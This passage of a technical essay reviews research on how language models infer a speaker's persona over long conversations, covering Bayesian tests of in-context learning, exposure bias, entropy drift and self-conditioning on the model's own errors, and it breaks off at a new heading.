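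Here a real language model succeeds far outside its training length, and the modification suggests why. A layer that can attend only 4,000 tokens back never has to process a longer distance, so each of its calculations resembles one from training. But the test requires finding a single fact that stands out from filler text, so a model could pass it and still fail to add up weak evidence from 300 replies.

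### Combining separately learned skills

The fourth premise concerns combining skills, since a network that handles dialogue and long documents well separately may still be unable to use both skills on one input.

Altabaa and colleagues' networks learned to look up an item at a position named in the input. They also learned to decide whether the number of ones at a few fixed positions was odd or even, though rarely on inputs of size 64 or more. But even with direct training on the combined task, they didn't learn to look up two or three named positions and decide whether the number of ones there was odd or even. They did learn an easier combination, checking whether all or any of the items they had looked up were ones, but only up to sizes between 16 and 64. More data would probably have helped with this easier task.

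Chained lookups were also difficult. In a single lookup, the network finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and reads what came after it. Two attention layers can do this with a circuit called an *induction head*, which researchers have found in language models of many sizes. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) uses this circuit to study how transformers combine simpler operations. In Altabaa and colleagues' experiments, a single lookup carried over to longer inputs in 5 of the 27 configurations. When each lookup had to start from the previous one's result, the networks solved two in a row only at the smallest size and never solved three.

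#### Transferring a distance from one task to another

Books can teach a model to handle long dialogues only if it can learn to use distant text in one kind of document and apply that skill to another. *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) tests a small version of this transfer. A network reads ten tokens and has to reproduce them after a delay. In a second task, it reproduces only the even numbers among them. The context always has 256 tokens, so every position is familiar and only the distance between source and copy changes.

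Networks trained on distances from 15 to 25 tokens did well in that range and worse outside it. The drop was largest with rotary position encoding, the standard choice in large language models. Networks without position encoding did best. Training on a wider range of distances helped, but doubling the range less than doubled the gain outside it.

Nevermann and Gros then trained one network on both tasks, with distances of 15 to 25 for full copying and 25 to 35 for selective copying. If distance were a separate skill, each task should have improved at the distances used to train the other. With rotary encoding, adding the second task mostly worsened performance at untrained distances. With the other two methods, it mostly helped at moderately unfamiliar distances and hurt at larger ones. When they moved selective copying to distances of 45 to 55, full copying with these two methods improved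 around those distances but got worse within its own trained range.

The networks had only eight layers and worked on random numbers, so we can't use them to estimate how much a language model gains from books. But they show that combining a familiar task with a familiar distance can produce an unfamiliar problem.

The mix of training data also matters. In Letey and colleagues' model, adding training tasks can increase the error on test tasks that resemble only a weakly represented part of the training distribution. Their measure of the mismatch between training and test tasks also predicted the ranking of a small two-layer transformer's errors, with a correlation of 0.99. A model may therefore handle a long dialogue poorly even if each part of the dialogue occurs somewhere in the training text.

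#### Dividing the input outside the network

A developer can also avoid long inputs by splitting them up. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) compares a plain language model with the same model inside a *harness*, a program that manages what the model reads. One harness stores the long text outside the model. The model writes code to divide the text, sends short pieces to other copies of itself and combines their answers. Each call then receives a familiar kind of input even if the whole task is new.

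The researchers trained both versions by reinforcement learning on short tasks only, then tested them on versions 2 to 64 times as long. The plain model often earned more reward on the training tasks, but it improved less on the longer ones. With the harness, performance on long tasks closely followed performance on short ones. This supports the idea behind the simulation criterion, except that a program, rather than the network, divides up the task.

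Evidence about a persona seems well suited to this treatment because log-odds add up. A program could split 300 turns into 15 blocks of 20, have a model estimate the evidence in each, and add the results. But if both personas tend to repeat their first closing line, the program would count the repeated line as new evidence in each block, and the total would greatly overstate the evidence. Even if the method worked, it would tell us little about how well a model infers the persona when it reads the whole conversation in one context, as in an ordinary chat.

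### An experiment for dialogues

None of these studies measured persona inference in long dialogues, and most changed several things at once when they made an input longer. A better test would vary the number of turns, the total length and the content separately, in artificial dialogues for which the exact answer is known. For example:

| Test conversation | Turns | Total tokens | Tokens per turn | Content |
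|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 15,000 | 750 | familiar |
| More turns | 300 | 15,000 | 50 | familiar |
| More text | 20 | 220,000 | 11,000 | familiar |
| Unusual content | 20 | 15,000 | 750 | unfamiliar |
| More turns and text | 300 | 220,000 | about 730 | familiar |
| All three | 300 | 220,000 | about 730 | unfamiliar |

The training dialogues would have to include turns of all these sizes, or a short turn would itself be new. The evidence about the speaker should also stay constant. With personas A and B, the 20-turn conversations could contain 7 replies with an offer of help and 13 without, and the 300-turn ones 147 with and 153 without. Both have 6 fewer replies with an offer than without, so an exact reasoner gives the next reply a 47% chance of ending with an offer in either case. A network that relied on proportions would make different predictions for the two lengths, because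 35% of the replies in the shorter conversations contain an offer, compared with 49% in the longer ones.

The effect of distance needs to be tested separately from that of length. Following Nevermann and Gros, one could keep the total length fixed and vary how far the informative replies are from the end, with replies in between that both personas would be equally likely to write.

One could test recombination by training three copies of the same transformer. The first would read only short dialogues, the second would also read long texts by a single speaker, and the third would read both of these plus a few long dialogues. If the second did as well as the third on 300-turn conversations, training on short dialogues and long texts would have been enough. If only the third did well, the network would have needed examples of long dialogues.

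Comparing the inference gap across test conversations would help locate a failure. If the gap grew with the number of turns while total length stayed fixed, that would suggest a problem with turn count. If it grew with total length while the number of turns stayed at 20, that would suggest a problem with distant text. If neither change caused much of a gap alone but the two together did, the likely problem would be combining the skills of handling many turns and using distant text.

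The test is harder to run on a pretrained model because the exact answer is unknown and the number of turns is evidence about the speaker. If the model's predictions change at turn 300, it could be failing to extrapolate or correctly inferring something from the length of the conversation.

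## Large language models tested against Bayesian updating

Researchers can test a pretrained language model against Bayesian updating without an exact posterior for comparison. They can check for properties that exact updating would have under any prior, or give the model so much simple data that the prior hardly affects the right answer. Falck and colleagues did both in 2024.

### Invented coin flips and patients

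They gave language models a list of observations, had the models continue the list many times, and tested whether the invented values changed later predictions on average, which would violate the martingale property. They used three kinds of data:

- 50 coin flips, with a probability of heads of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7
- 100 measurements that vary around a fixed mean
- 80 patient records in words, in which 70% of patients with a symptom have a disease, compared with 30% of those without it

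One test statistic compares the average of the early invented values with the average of later ones. If a model invents heads 30% of the time at first and 40% of the time later, its belief has drifted. Another uses the rule that, for invented values $Z_i$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Z_{i+k+1}-Z_{i+1})\,Z_i\big]=0.$$

For an exact reasoner, an invented head raises the chance of heads equally for the next flip and the tenth one after it. A model that tends to repeat its last value raises the chance more for the next flip, which makes the expression negative.

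Falck and colleagues compared each statistic with the range that an exact Bayesian predictor produced under the same sampling procedure. The predictor's prior barely affected this range. After 50 flips, the ranges from a uniform prior and from a prior with a mean of about one head in twelve flips differed by roughly 0.0001.

When the models generated 25 more coin flips, most stayed within the range, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Violations were more frequent when they generated 100. On the measurements, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property, and on the patient records both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did.

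A third statistic measures uncertainty as the spread among estimates from different continuations. This spread should shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of real observations $n$ grows. It shrank more slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, while Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. The models are now old, and the tests assume exchangeable data, but dialogue isn't exchangeable. Repeating the last value is a mistake with coin flips, but it can be right in a conversation, where a speaker who has just used a closing line may well use it again. A model could fail the coin test because of a tendency that helps it predict dialogue.

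However, they caution that a departure from Bayesian prediction becomes more likely as any text gets longer. If a model has a 1% chance of departing at each step, the chance of at least one departure is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Because they often saw poor approximations on long continuations, they kept the continuations short and made the tests robust to outliers. The violations they report are therefore the more serious ones.

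### Repeated answers to one question

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, looked for the same drift in question answering. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer a multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context. Each answer is a single letter, so they could read the probability of every option directly from the network. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off.

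A stable average is necessary for the martingale property, but it isn't sufficient. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 30% whenever its last answer was A, and 70% whenever it was B. Averaged over many runs, the probability of A stays at 50%. But when the current probability is 30%, the expected next one is

$$0.3\times 0.3+0.7\times 0.7=0.58,$$

where an exact reasoner's would still be 0.30.

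Kim and colleagues therefore also compared predictions for the next answer with predictions several answers ahead, starting from the same history. By this measure, drift fell when they included in the prompt a few answers sampled separately beforehand. It fell further when they fine-tuned the model to make its early predictions match its later ones. Both results held for Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

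A model's predictions can become stable and still be less accurate than they were at the start. On a set of commonsense questions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 78% of the time when asked directly. When Kim and colleagues instead had it answer repeatedly and took its most frequent answer over a long series, accuracy was 50%. Accuracy returned to 78% when the prompt contained five separately sampled answers. Some of the loss may come from the unusual instruction to keep answering.

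### The cost of depending on order

Exact predictions from exchangeable data don't depend on the order of the examples, but a language model's often do. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian prediction and ask how much it costs. Let $b$ be the exact prediction, $q_g$ the model's prediction when the examples come in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of $q_g$ over all orders. Then

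$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_g)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,$$

where $J$ is never negative and measures the loss from using a single order instead of the average.

For example, suppose the exact probability of heads is 70%, and a model predicts 90% with the examples in one order and 50% in the other. The two predictions average to 70%, so the first term is zero. But each prediction is made from only one order, and the average gap is 0.118 nats, all of it in $J$.

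The measured losses were small on simple data. After 256 examples, Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.020 bits per prediction on coin flips and 0.039 bits on sequences of four symbols. The 14-billion-parameter version lost 0.011 and 0.022 bits. Before scoring, Chlon and colleagues mixed 1% uniform guessing into the predictions, which limits the penalty for a confident mistake. On linear regression with one input, the smaller model lost 0.388 bits after 25 examples and 0.131 after 100. With two inputs, it lost 0.669 and 0.318.

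This partly answers Falck and colleagues, because a model can violate exact Bayesian rules and still predict almost as well as a Bayesian reasoner. However, a small loss per prediction can hide important errors, as it did for the reasoner with a ten-reply memory, whose gap was smaller than any of these losses.

These losses also differ from the inference gap $G(c)$, because Chlon and colleagues compared the model with a Bayesian predictor they chose for each task, whereas $G(c)$ compares it with its own training distribution. With 256 coin flips, the two comparisons should nearly agree, provided the model processes the list as coin flips.

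### A Bayesian law for average curves

Another approach is to measure how a model's predictions improve as examples accumulate, and see whether a Bayesian formula fits the curve. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive such a formula for a prompt whose examples all come from one task. Let $P^+$ be the probability that this task gives to each example, $P^-$ the probability that the other tasks give to it, and $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ the priors. After $n$ examples, the expected probability of the next one is

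$$\frac{\rho^+(P^+)^{Kn+1}+\rho^-(P^-)^{Kn+1}}{\rho^+(P^+)^{Kn}+\rho^-(P^-)^{Kn}}.$$

This is the average of $P^+$ and $P^-$, weighted by the posterior. The derivation treats the examples as identical, so each one adds the same amount to the log-odds. The formula departs from exact inference only through $K$, an efficiency that Arora and colleagues fit to the data. With $K=1$ the formula is Bayes' rule, and with $K=0.5$ each example adds half as much to the log-odds. In the A/B example, B becomes the more probable persona after five consecutive replies without an offer of help if $K=1$, and after ten if $K=0.5$.

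They tested the law on small transformers trained on artificial text like that of Xie and colleagues, with five equally common sources. The table gives each law's error as a percentage of the average probability, first with the law fitted to the whole curve, then with it fitted to the first 5% and tested on the rest.

| Law | Error on the whole curve | Error on the remaining 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2.74% | 6.21% |
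| Bounded power law | 2.72% | 11.38% |
| Logistic | 2.68% | 8.14% |
| Bayesian | 2.79% | 4.93% |

All four laws fit the whole curve about equally well, so a good fit is weak evidence of what the network computes. The Bayesian law best predicted the rest of the curve from its start. Its fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as expected for five equally common sources, and its $K$ rose when the examples were longer and so more informative.

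Arora and colleagues also fitted the law to language models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Comparing the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, they report that post-training lowered the prior probability of unwanted behaviour but didn't make the model slower to learn it from context. If this holds for personas in general, post-training raises the Assistant's prior log-odds but doesn't change how much evidence each turn adds.

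#### Why averages can look Bayesian

A Bayesian law can describe the average over many prompts even if the model doesn't follow Bayes' rule on any of them. For example, a model might ignore the evidence up to some point in each prompt and then switch completely to the right task. If the switch comes at a different point in each prompt, the average over a thousand prompts is a smooth curve, much like the one a model would produce by accumulating evidence gradually. In the order example above, averaging the two orders similarly hid errors of 20 percentage points.

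The fitted values can also hide a systematic error. A model that gives every example half its proper weight fits the law perfectly with $K=0.5$. Determining whether $K=0.5$ is an error requires knowing how much evidence an example contains, which is usually unknown when a language model reads ordinary text.

### Evidence that grows more slowly than the conversation

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* reports the S-shaped rise of belief from experiments on personas. The researchers filled the context with up to 128 short exchanges in which the user asks whether a statement is something the assistant would say, and the assistant answers as a persona would. The personas had traits such as narcissism or a belief that life has no meaning. The matching answer was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model couldn't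 match the persona by always agreeing. The researchers measured the probability of a matching answer to a new question, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and also in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

If each answer carried the same evidence, the log-odds for the persona would grow in proportion to the number of answers $N$. The researchers instead fitted

$$\text{log-odds}=b+a\,m+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

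Here $b$ is the starting value and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence from the answers. The exponent $\alpha$ discounts later answers. When it is zero, the evidence grows in proportion to $N$, and when it is larger, each new answer adds less than the one before. The term $a\,m$ is the effect of *activation steering*, in which the researchers add a vector of strength $m$ to the network's hidden state to push it toward or away from the persona. In this formula, steering acts like a change in the prior.

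#### What the discount does to personas A and B

The effect on a long conversation can be large. In the A/B example, B writes the conversation, the log-odds for A start at 2.197, and each turn lowers them by 0.1 on average. If the total after $N$ turns is instead $0.1\,N^{1-\alpha}$, the log-odds cross zero at

$$N^*=\left(\frac{2.197}{0.1}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

| Discount $\alpha$ | Turns until B becomes the more probable persona |
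|---|---|
| 0 (exact inference) | 22 |
| 0.1 | 31 |
| 0.25 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 483 |
| 0.75 | about 233,000 |

These values of $\alpha$ were chosen for illustration and have not been measured. With $\alpha=0.5$, a reasoner at turn 100 would typically still assign A a probability of 77%, whereas exact inference gives 0.04%. Its inference gap would be about 0.06 nats per reply, compared with 0.08 nats if it never updated.

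If A writes the conversation, the discount causes a much smaller error, as with the network that never updated. At turn 100, the reasoner would give A a probability of about 96% instead of nearly 100%.

#### How far the fit reaches

The formula predicted the models' answers with a correlation of 0.98, averaged over the five personas, at steering strengths that the researchers had held out from fitting. They didn't hold out context lengths, so the correlation shows that the formula can predict the effect of a new steering strength on contexts of up to 128 answers, but not that the same curve continues to 483 turns.

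The researchers fitted the formula to averages over many contexts, and they note that it describes the averages better than it describes the raw data. The warning about averages therefore applies here too. They built the slower growth into the formula based on earlier observations that predictions improve with context along a power law. The good fit supports a curve of this shape but doesn't explain why evidence should count for less as it accumulates.

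### Under-updating or a sensible discount

One explanation is that the network updates too little. Its inference gap would then grow with the length of the conversation, at least when the persona is unlikely. Ujváry and colleagues saw something similar in their small transformers, which were less likely than exact inference to settle on a single source.

The other explanation is that later answers contain less new evidence. The 128 statements about a persona come from one questionnaire and overlap in meaning. Someone who has agreed with twenty statements about deserving special treatment will probably agree with the twenty-first, whatever else is true of them, so that answer adds little evidence about which kind of person they are. A reasoner that gave all 128 answers full weight would be overconfident.

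Exact inference can also produce slow growth without any overlap between statements, if speakers come in more than two kinds. Suppose each speaker gives the persona's answer at some fixed rate, which can be anything from 0% to 100%, and that the prior over these rates is a Beta(1, 9) distribution, with an average of 10%. After $N$ matching answers in a row, the exact probability of another is

$$\frac{1+N}{10+N}.$$

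The probability of a matching answer is 10% at the start, 50% after eight answers and 93% after 128. After $N$ answers, the log-odds of a match are $\ln\frac{1+N}{9}$, which eventually grow more slowly than any power of $N$. The probability follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of $N$. A reasoner that behaves this way has no inference gap, because the rivals that remain plausible after the first hundred answers behave almost exactly like the persona, and further answers can barely separate them from it.

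The slow growth in the experiments is therefore weak evidence of a gap. The same study found similar curves when a model had to learn new meanings for the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" from labelled sentences about finance. Overlap between the examples is a less convincing explanation there, since a few sentences of each kind should reveal the new meanings. But even an exact reasoner would learn more slowly if it allowed for the possibility that some labels were wrong.

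Varying how much the statements overlap could separate the explanations. An exact reasoner should learn much more from 128 statements about different aspects of a persona than from 128 rewordings of one statement. If a model's discount were about the same for both, the network would probably be applying it regardless of the evidence. If the discount were much larger for the rewordings, the model would be accounting for at least some of the overlap.

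### Persona weights inside the network

Yan and colleagues examined the same process another way, using statements from the same collection and reading persona weights from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's hidden states. The correct persona's weight rose, as Bayes' rule requires, but slowly.

If these weights were posterior probabilities, each statement would be very weak evidence. Going from one third to 0.95 multiplies the odds by 38, which is 3.6 nats of evidence, or less than 0.03 nats per statement over 128 statements. Statements written to express a persona should provide more evidence than that. If each were only 2.7 times as probable under the right persona as under either alternative, an exact reasoner would pass 0.95 after four statements.

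This could be under-updating, or the hidden state might approach the persona's corner of the triangle slowly even when the model's predictions have already settled. The weights may also be imprecise, because they come from treating the hidden state as a mixture of the three personas' task vectors, which accounted for at most about 85% of its variation. Yan and colleagues call the result qualitative because they had no exact posterior for comparison.

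In both persona experiments, the lines in the context came from a prepared collection, and every line was evidence for the same persona. A real conversation has long stretches with almost no information about the speaker, mixed with the model's own replies.

### Training on a Bayesian's answers

If a model updates badly, further training may help. Qiu (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this by training models to imitate an exact Bayesian reasoner. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, recommends one, and then learns which one the user preferred. The user's preferences stay the same throughout, so the model can infer them from the choices. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without this training often use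 simple rules, such as assuming everyone wants the cheapest option.

A Bayesian assistant keeps a probability for every possible set of preferences, updates these probabilities after each choice, and recommends the flight with the highest expected value to the user. One version of the language model was trained on this assistant's recommendations, including those that turned out wrong, and another was trained on the flights the user chose.

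*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) retested these models, mainly the versions of Gemma-2 9B. The version trained on Bayesian recommendations agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, and the version trained on the user's true choices agreed 69% of the time. The untrained model agreed about as often as expected from guessing, which is 33%.

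A model learns more from a Bayesian assistant's guesses than from the right answers, probably because the right answers depend on preferences the conversation hasn't yet revealed. In the first round, the model can't infer what the user wants, so the right answer is partly noise, while the assistant's guess depends only on what the model has seen.

This comparison comes closer to measuring an amortization gap than anything else in this section. With unlimited data, training on true choices should also lead a network to the exact probability of each choice, by the same argument that Müller and colleagues used for their forecaster. The model trained on Bayesian recommendations has the same architecture as the one trained on true choices, so that architecture can express a better answer than the second model reached. Much of the difference between 69% and 84% is therefore probably due to training.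 The comparison doesn't measure the gap exactly, because the flight a user is most likely to choose isn't always the one with the highest expected value.

The models also showed some signs of exact updating that their training didn't directly reward. Reordering the first four rounds didn't significantly change either trained model's agreement with the Bayesian assistant. When the model trained on Bayesian recommendations was wrong, it gave the assistant's second and last choices average probabilities of 52% and 17%. For the other model, these figures were 48% and 26%.

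#### Knowing and using

Tsvilodub and colleagues then looked for the beliefs behind the recommendations by fitting *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's hidden state, to recover the Bayesian assistant's probabilities for the user's preferences. The probes partly succeeded in the middle layers of both trained models. After four rounds, the recovered probabilities diverged from the Bayesian assistant's by 0.25 for the model trained on Bayesian recommendations and 0.40 for the other. The probes recovered almost nothing from the untrained model.

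To test whether the models' beliefs were good enough, the researchers fed them into the Bayesian assistant's decision rule. The model trained on Bayesian recommendations did about as well as its beliefs allowed. The model trained on true choices did worse than its beliefs allowed, so it failed to use some of its information about the user. Copying beliefs from the first model into the second improved the second model's recommendations, but they were still worse than the first model's.

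A developer could try the same kind of training on personas, using artificial dialogues for which the exact answer is known, such as those between a user and persona A or B. Encouragingly, Qiu reports that models transfer what they learn to new domains. But the flight task lasts only five rounds, its hidden variable is the user's preferences, and the user states a clear choice in every round. A model that learned to update over five rounds might still apply the wrong cutoff after 300, like the network in the previous section that was trained only on 20-turn conversations.

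The unused information in the second model also affects how to interpret the persona weights that Yan and colleagues found. A model's hidden state may assign the right persona a weight of 0.95 even when its replies don't reflect that persona. A test of persona inference in long conversations would need to measure both the hidden states and the probabilities of the next reply.

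## Models that condition on their own output

In the persona experiments above, researchers prepared the text that the models read. In a real chat, the assistant has written about half of the messages in its context. Pretraining gives a model little practice at continuing from its own output, because the model always predicts the next token of a document from that document's earlier text, a procedure called *teacher forcing*. *Exposure bias* is the mismatch between training a model on other writers' text and having it generate from its own.

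An exact reasoner has no exposure bias. Under plain sampling its text has the same distribution as the training text, which is why its average belief about the persona stays constant. A trained network's text differs slightly from the training text at each token, and the differences add up. If the average gap is $d$ nats per token, the probability of any event $E$ in a text of $T$ tokens can differ between the training process and the network by at most

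$$|P_{\text{training}}(E)-P_{\text{network}}(E)|\le\sqrt{dT/2}.$$

With $d=0.01$, the limit is 32 percentage points after 20 tokens and 100 after 200, at which point it no longer rules anything out. The average round in WildChat is longer than 200 tokens, so a low training loss guarantees little about the contexts a network generates.

### How errors could accumulate

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, borrow a bound from *imitation learning*, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. A program that learns to drive from recordings of a good driver may never see how to get back onto the road. For a language model, the context is the situation, the next token is the action, and the expert is the process behind the human text. Let $\epsilon$ be the model's average error per token on human-written contexts, and let $R$ be its total error over $T$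 tokens when it continues its own text. The bound is

$$T\epsilon\le R\le T^2\epsilon.$$

The lower limit describes a model that does as well on its own text as on human text. At the upper limit, one mistake can spoil every token after it. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of making a new mistake at each of 100 tokens. If each mistake affects only one token, the expected number of bad tokens is 0.1. The expected number is about 1 if the model recovers ten tokens after a mistake, and 4.9 if it never recovers. The bound doesn't determine which of these cases applies to a real model.

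It also rests on assumptions that a language model may not meet. The upper limit requires an error measure at least as large as the chance of a mistake, but the KL divergence used here can be smaller. If the expert gives two tokens equal probability and the model gives them 57% and 43%, the divergence is only 0.01 nats, although the model misplaces 7% of the probability. The lower limit fails for a model that predicts better on its own text than on human text.

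Arora and colleagues tested a small GPT-2 model on 20,000 Wikipedia prompts, with texts of up to 512 tokens, using a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia as a stand-in for the expert. The model made 39% more error with plain sampling than it would have without accumulation, and 61% more when it always chose the most probable token. The excess grew roughly in proportion to length, as the theory predicts for accumulating errors. The 39% excess is far below the theory's upper limit, which would allow the total error to be several hundred times as large as without accumulation. The stand-in expert is also a network, so its own predictions may be poor on strange text.

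### Recovery from distorted text

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, came to a different conclusion. They trained a 4-layer transformer entirely on text generated by a 16-layer transformer. They could then use the larger network to compute the correct next-token probabilities for any context, including one the smaller network had written. Their experiment is an unusually direct comparison of the inference gap on a network's own text and on training text, although they measured the gap with a distance other than the KL divergence.

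The smaller network's error was only about 1% to 3% larger on its own text than on the source's text, and it didn't grow as the text went from 20 to 60 tokens. Shuffling the words of the source's text made the error almost 90% larger. The network was therefore sensitive to bad contexts, but its own text wasn't bad enough to increase the error much.

In another experiment, He and colleagues gave a model trained on Wikipedia a shuffled passage and let it continue. Its writing improved as it moved further from the shuffled words, an effect they call *self-recovery*. Human raters also scored continuations of the model's own text only about 1% lower for quality and 3% lower for consistency with the context than continuations of real text.

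A model can even continue its own output more easily than outside data. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on continuing lists of random numbers. The first number they added was biased in fewer test conditions when they had generated the list themselves.

He and colleagues' longest contexts had about 100 tokens, fewer than many single chatbot replies, so their results are limited evidence about conversations. Recovery can also be hard to recognize from the loss alone. *When Noise Lowers The Loss* (2026) found that noise in the context briefly raised the loss of music models, which then adapted quickly but made increasingly unstable predictions.

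He et al. also argue that ordinary training should prevent severe exposure bias. They construct a toy model that predicts badly only after the letter A. The model starts 90% of its strings with A, although only half of the real strings start that way, so its average error is 0.36 on its own text and 0.20 on real text. They think training is unlikely to produce such a model, because a network should predict worst after openings that are rare in training, and it should rarely write those openings.

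This argument works well for text that a base model writes from scratch, but it is weaker for an assistant, because the user keeps the conversation going and post-training makes assistant replies much more probable than they were in the pretraining text. A long assistant conversation can therefore be common in use even though it was rare in pretraining.

### Rising entropy in long generations

An exact reasoner should on average be as uncertain about the next token in its own text as in training text. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, found that this wasn't true of the models of the time. The paper measures uncertainty as *perplexity*, roughly the number of plausible next words. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on human text and rose to 61.2 in long texts it generated. Another transformer's perplexity rose from 28.1 to 34.7.

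*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) repeated the measurement on newer base models with up to 72 billion parameters, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. As the text got longer, their loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly, while their entropy on text they generated kept rising. Entropy rose at about the same rate in large and small models on articles and stories, but more slowly in the larger models on programs.

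Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model in which generation goes off course whenever it produces a token that training contained only once. If the $i$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, then after training on $m$ tokens the chance of producing such a rare one is proportional to

$$m^{1/\alpha-1}.$$

They measured $\alpha\approx1.5$ for programs and $\alpha\approx1.1$ for stories. With a thousand times more training data, the chance falls to a tenth for programs but only to about half for stories. There are always more rare words and ideas to learn, so extra data removes this kind of error very slowly.

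Rising entropy shows that a network's text is drifting away from human text, but not that the network's inference is getting worse, since an exact reasoner would also be less sure what follows incoherent text. Separating drift from worse inference requires the correct probabilities for the incoherent text, which He and colleagues had only because they controlled the source.

Post-trained assistants may drift in the opposite direction. Cao and colleagues report that instruction tuning lowers entropy but raises the loss on human text, and that the largest tuned models now have too little entropy. In the example with personas A and B, a reasoner that always wrote its most probable reply ended at A in every run. An assistant with too little entropy could also settle on the most probable persona more often than the prior warrants.

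### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied the effect of a model's own errors over many turns. They gave each model a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model has to add that word's number to a running total and report the result. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning, only looking up a number and adding it.

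All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models lasted longer, but even Qwen3-32B, the best in this test, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have about an even chance of getting through 69 turns, but the measured accuracy fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the fall in accuracy wasn't just earlier mistakes carried forward.

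#### Changing the history

The decline could come from the context's length or from the errors in it. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. This changed the number of errors while keeping the length about the same.

Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length alone had some effect. This effect shrank with model size and almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, and increasing model size didn't fix this. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect *self-conditioning*.

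Self-conditioning can be a correct inference about the speaker. Suppose careful speakers make errors in 1% of turns and careless ones in 40%, and that 1% of speakers are careless. An exact reasoner starts with a 1.4% chance of an error in the next turn. After seeing two errors in ten turns, it raises the probability that the speaker is careless to 23% and the chance of another error to about 10%. A model that predicts text well should therefore make more mistakes after reading its own mistakes, so the effect alone doesn't show an inference gap. This would also explain why larger models still show the effect, as Sinha and colleagues suggest by comparing it to in-context learning.

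#### The effect of reasoning first

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. With this reasoning switched on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting other models to write out their steps didn't remove the effect. Asking models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results, partly because the checks used up the context window and introduced new errors.

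Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may train a model to give the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The reasoning may also reduce the influence of earlier turns, since the chat history omits past reasoning and the models' new reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers. Removing older turns from the context also helped models without reasoning, which supports the second explanation.

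If reasoning makes a model depend less on its past answers, it could protect the model against past mistakes but also weaken the persona-convergence argument, which relies on good replies making further good replies more likely. A reasoning model might instead behave well because it works out each time what a good assistant should do, for example, but then a long record of good replies would give less assurance about the next one. The experiment tested only arithmetic, so it doesn't show whether reasoning also reduces the influence of earlier tone or values.

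#### Which part of the task fails

An overall error rate can hide which skill is failing. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) scored three skills separately on a 400-step task. At each step, Qwen3-8B received a record and had to number it, add two figures and say whether the record's code had appeared before. The model answered without reasoning first, and its answers stayed in its context.

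The model never got the number wrong in 8,000 steps across 20 runs. Its error rate on the current record's code and sum stayed around 0.4% per step, although it could have increased modestly. Recognising repeated codes became harder, with the chance of a first error rising from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. The late errors came from codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, and from new codes that the model wrongly reported as repeats. The rise remained when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, so self-conditioning probably doesn't explain all of it. However, this check had only five late errors per machine.

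The model numbered its records perfectly only when nothing disturbed the count. When Serval replaced one of the model's record numbers with a number ten too high, the model continued counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true number came before every later message, the model corrected itself within two steps in all 20. In a separate test, irrelevant text inserted before every message made the numbering fail in most runs. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable in that test. Of the 15 runs that received one, eight recovered for at least five steps, and four of those later failed again.

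These results come from one artificial task with instructions to keep a count, and mostly from one small model. Still, the model relied more on its own earlier number than on the records in its context, from which it could in principle have recounted.

### When a model's own claims become evidence

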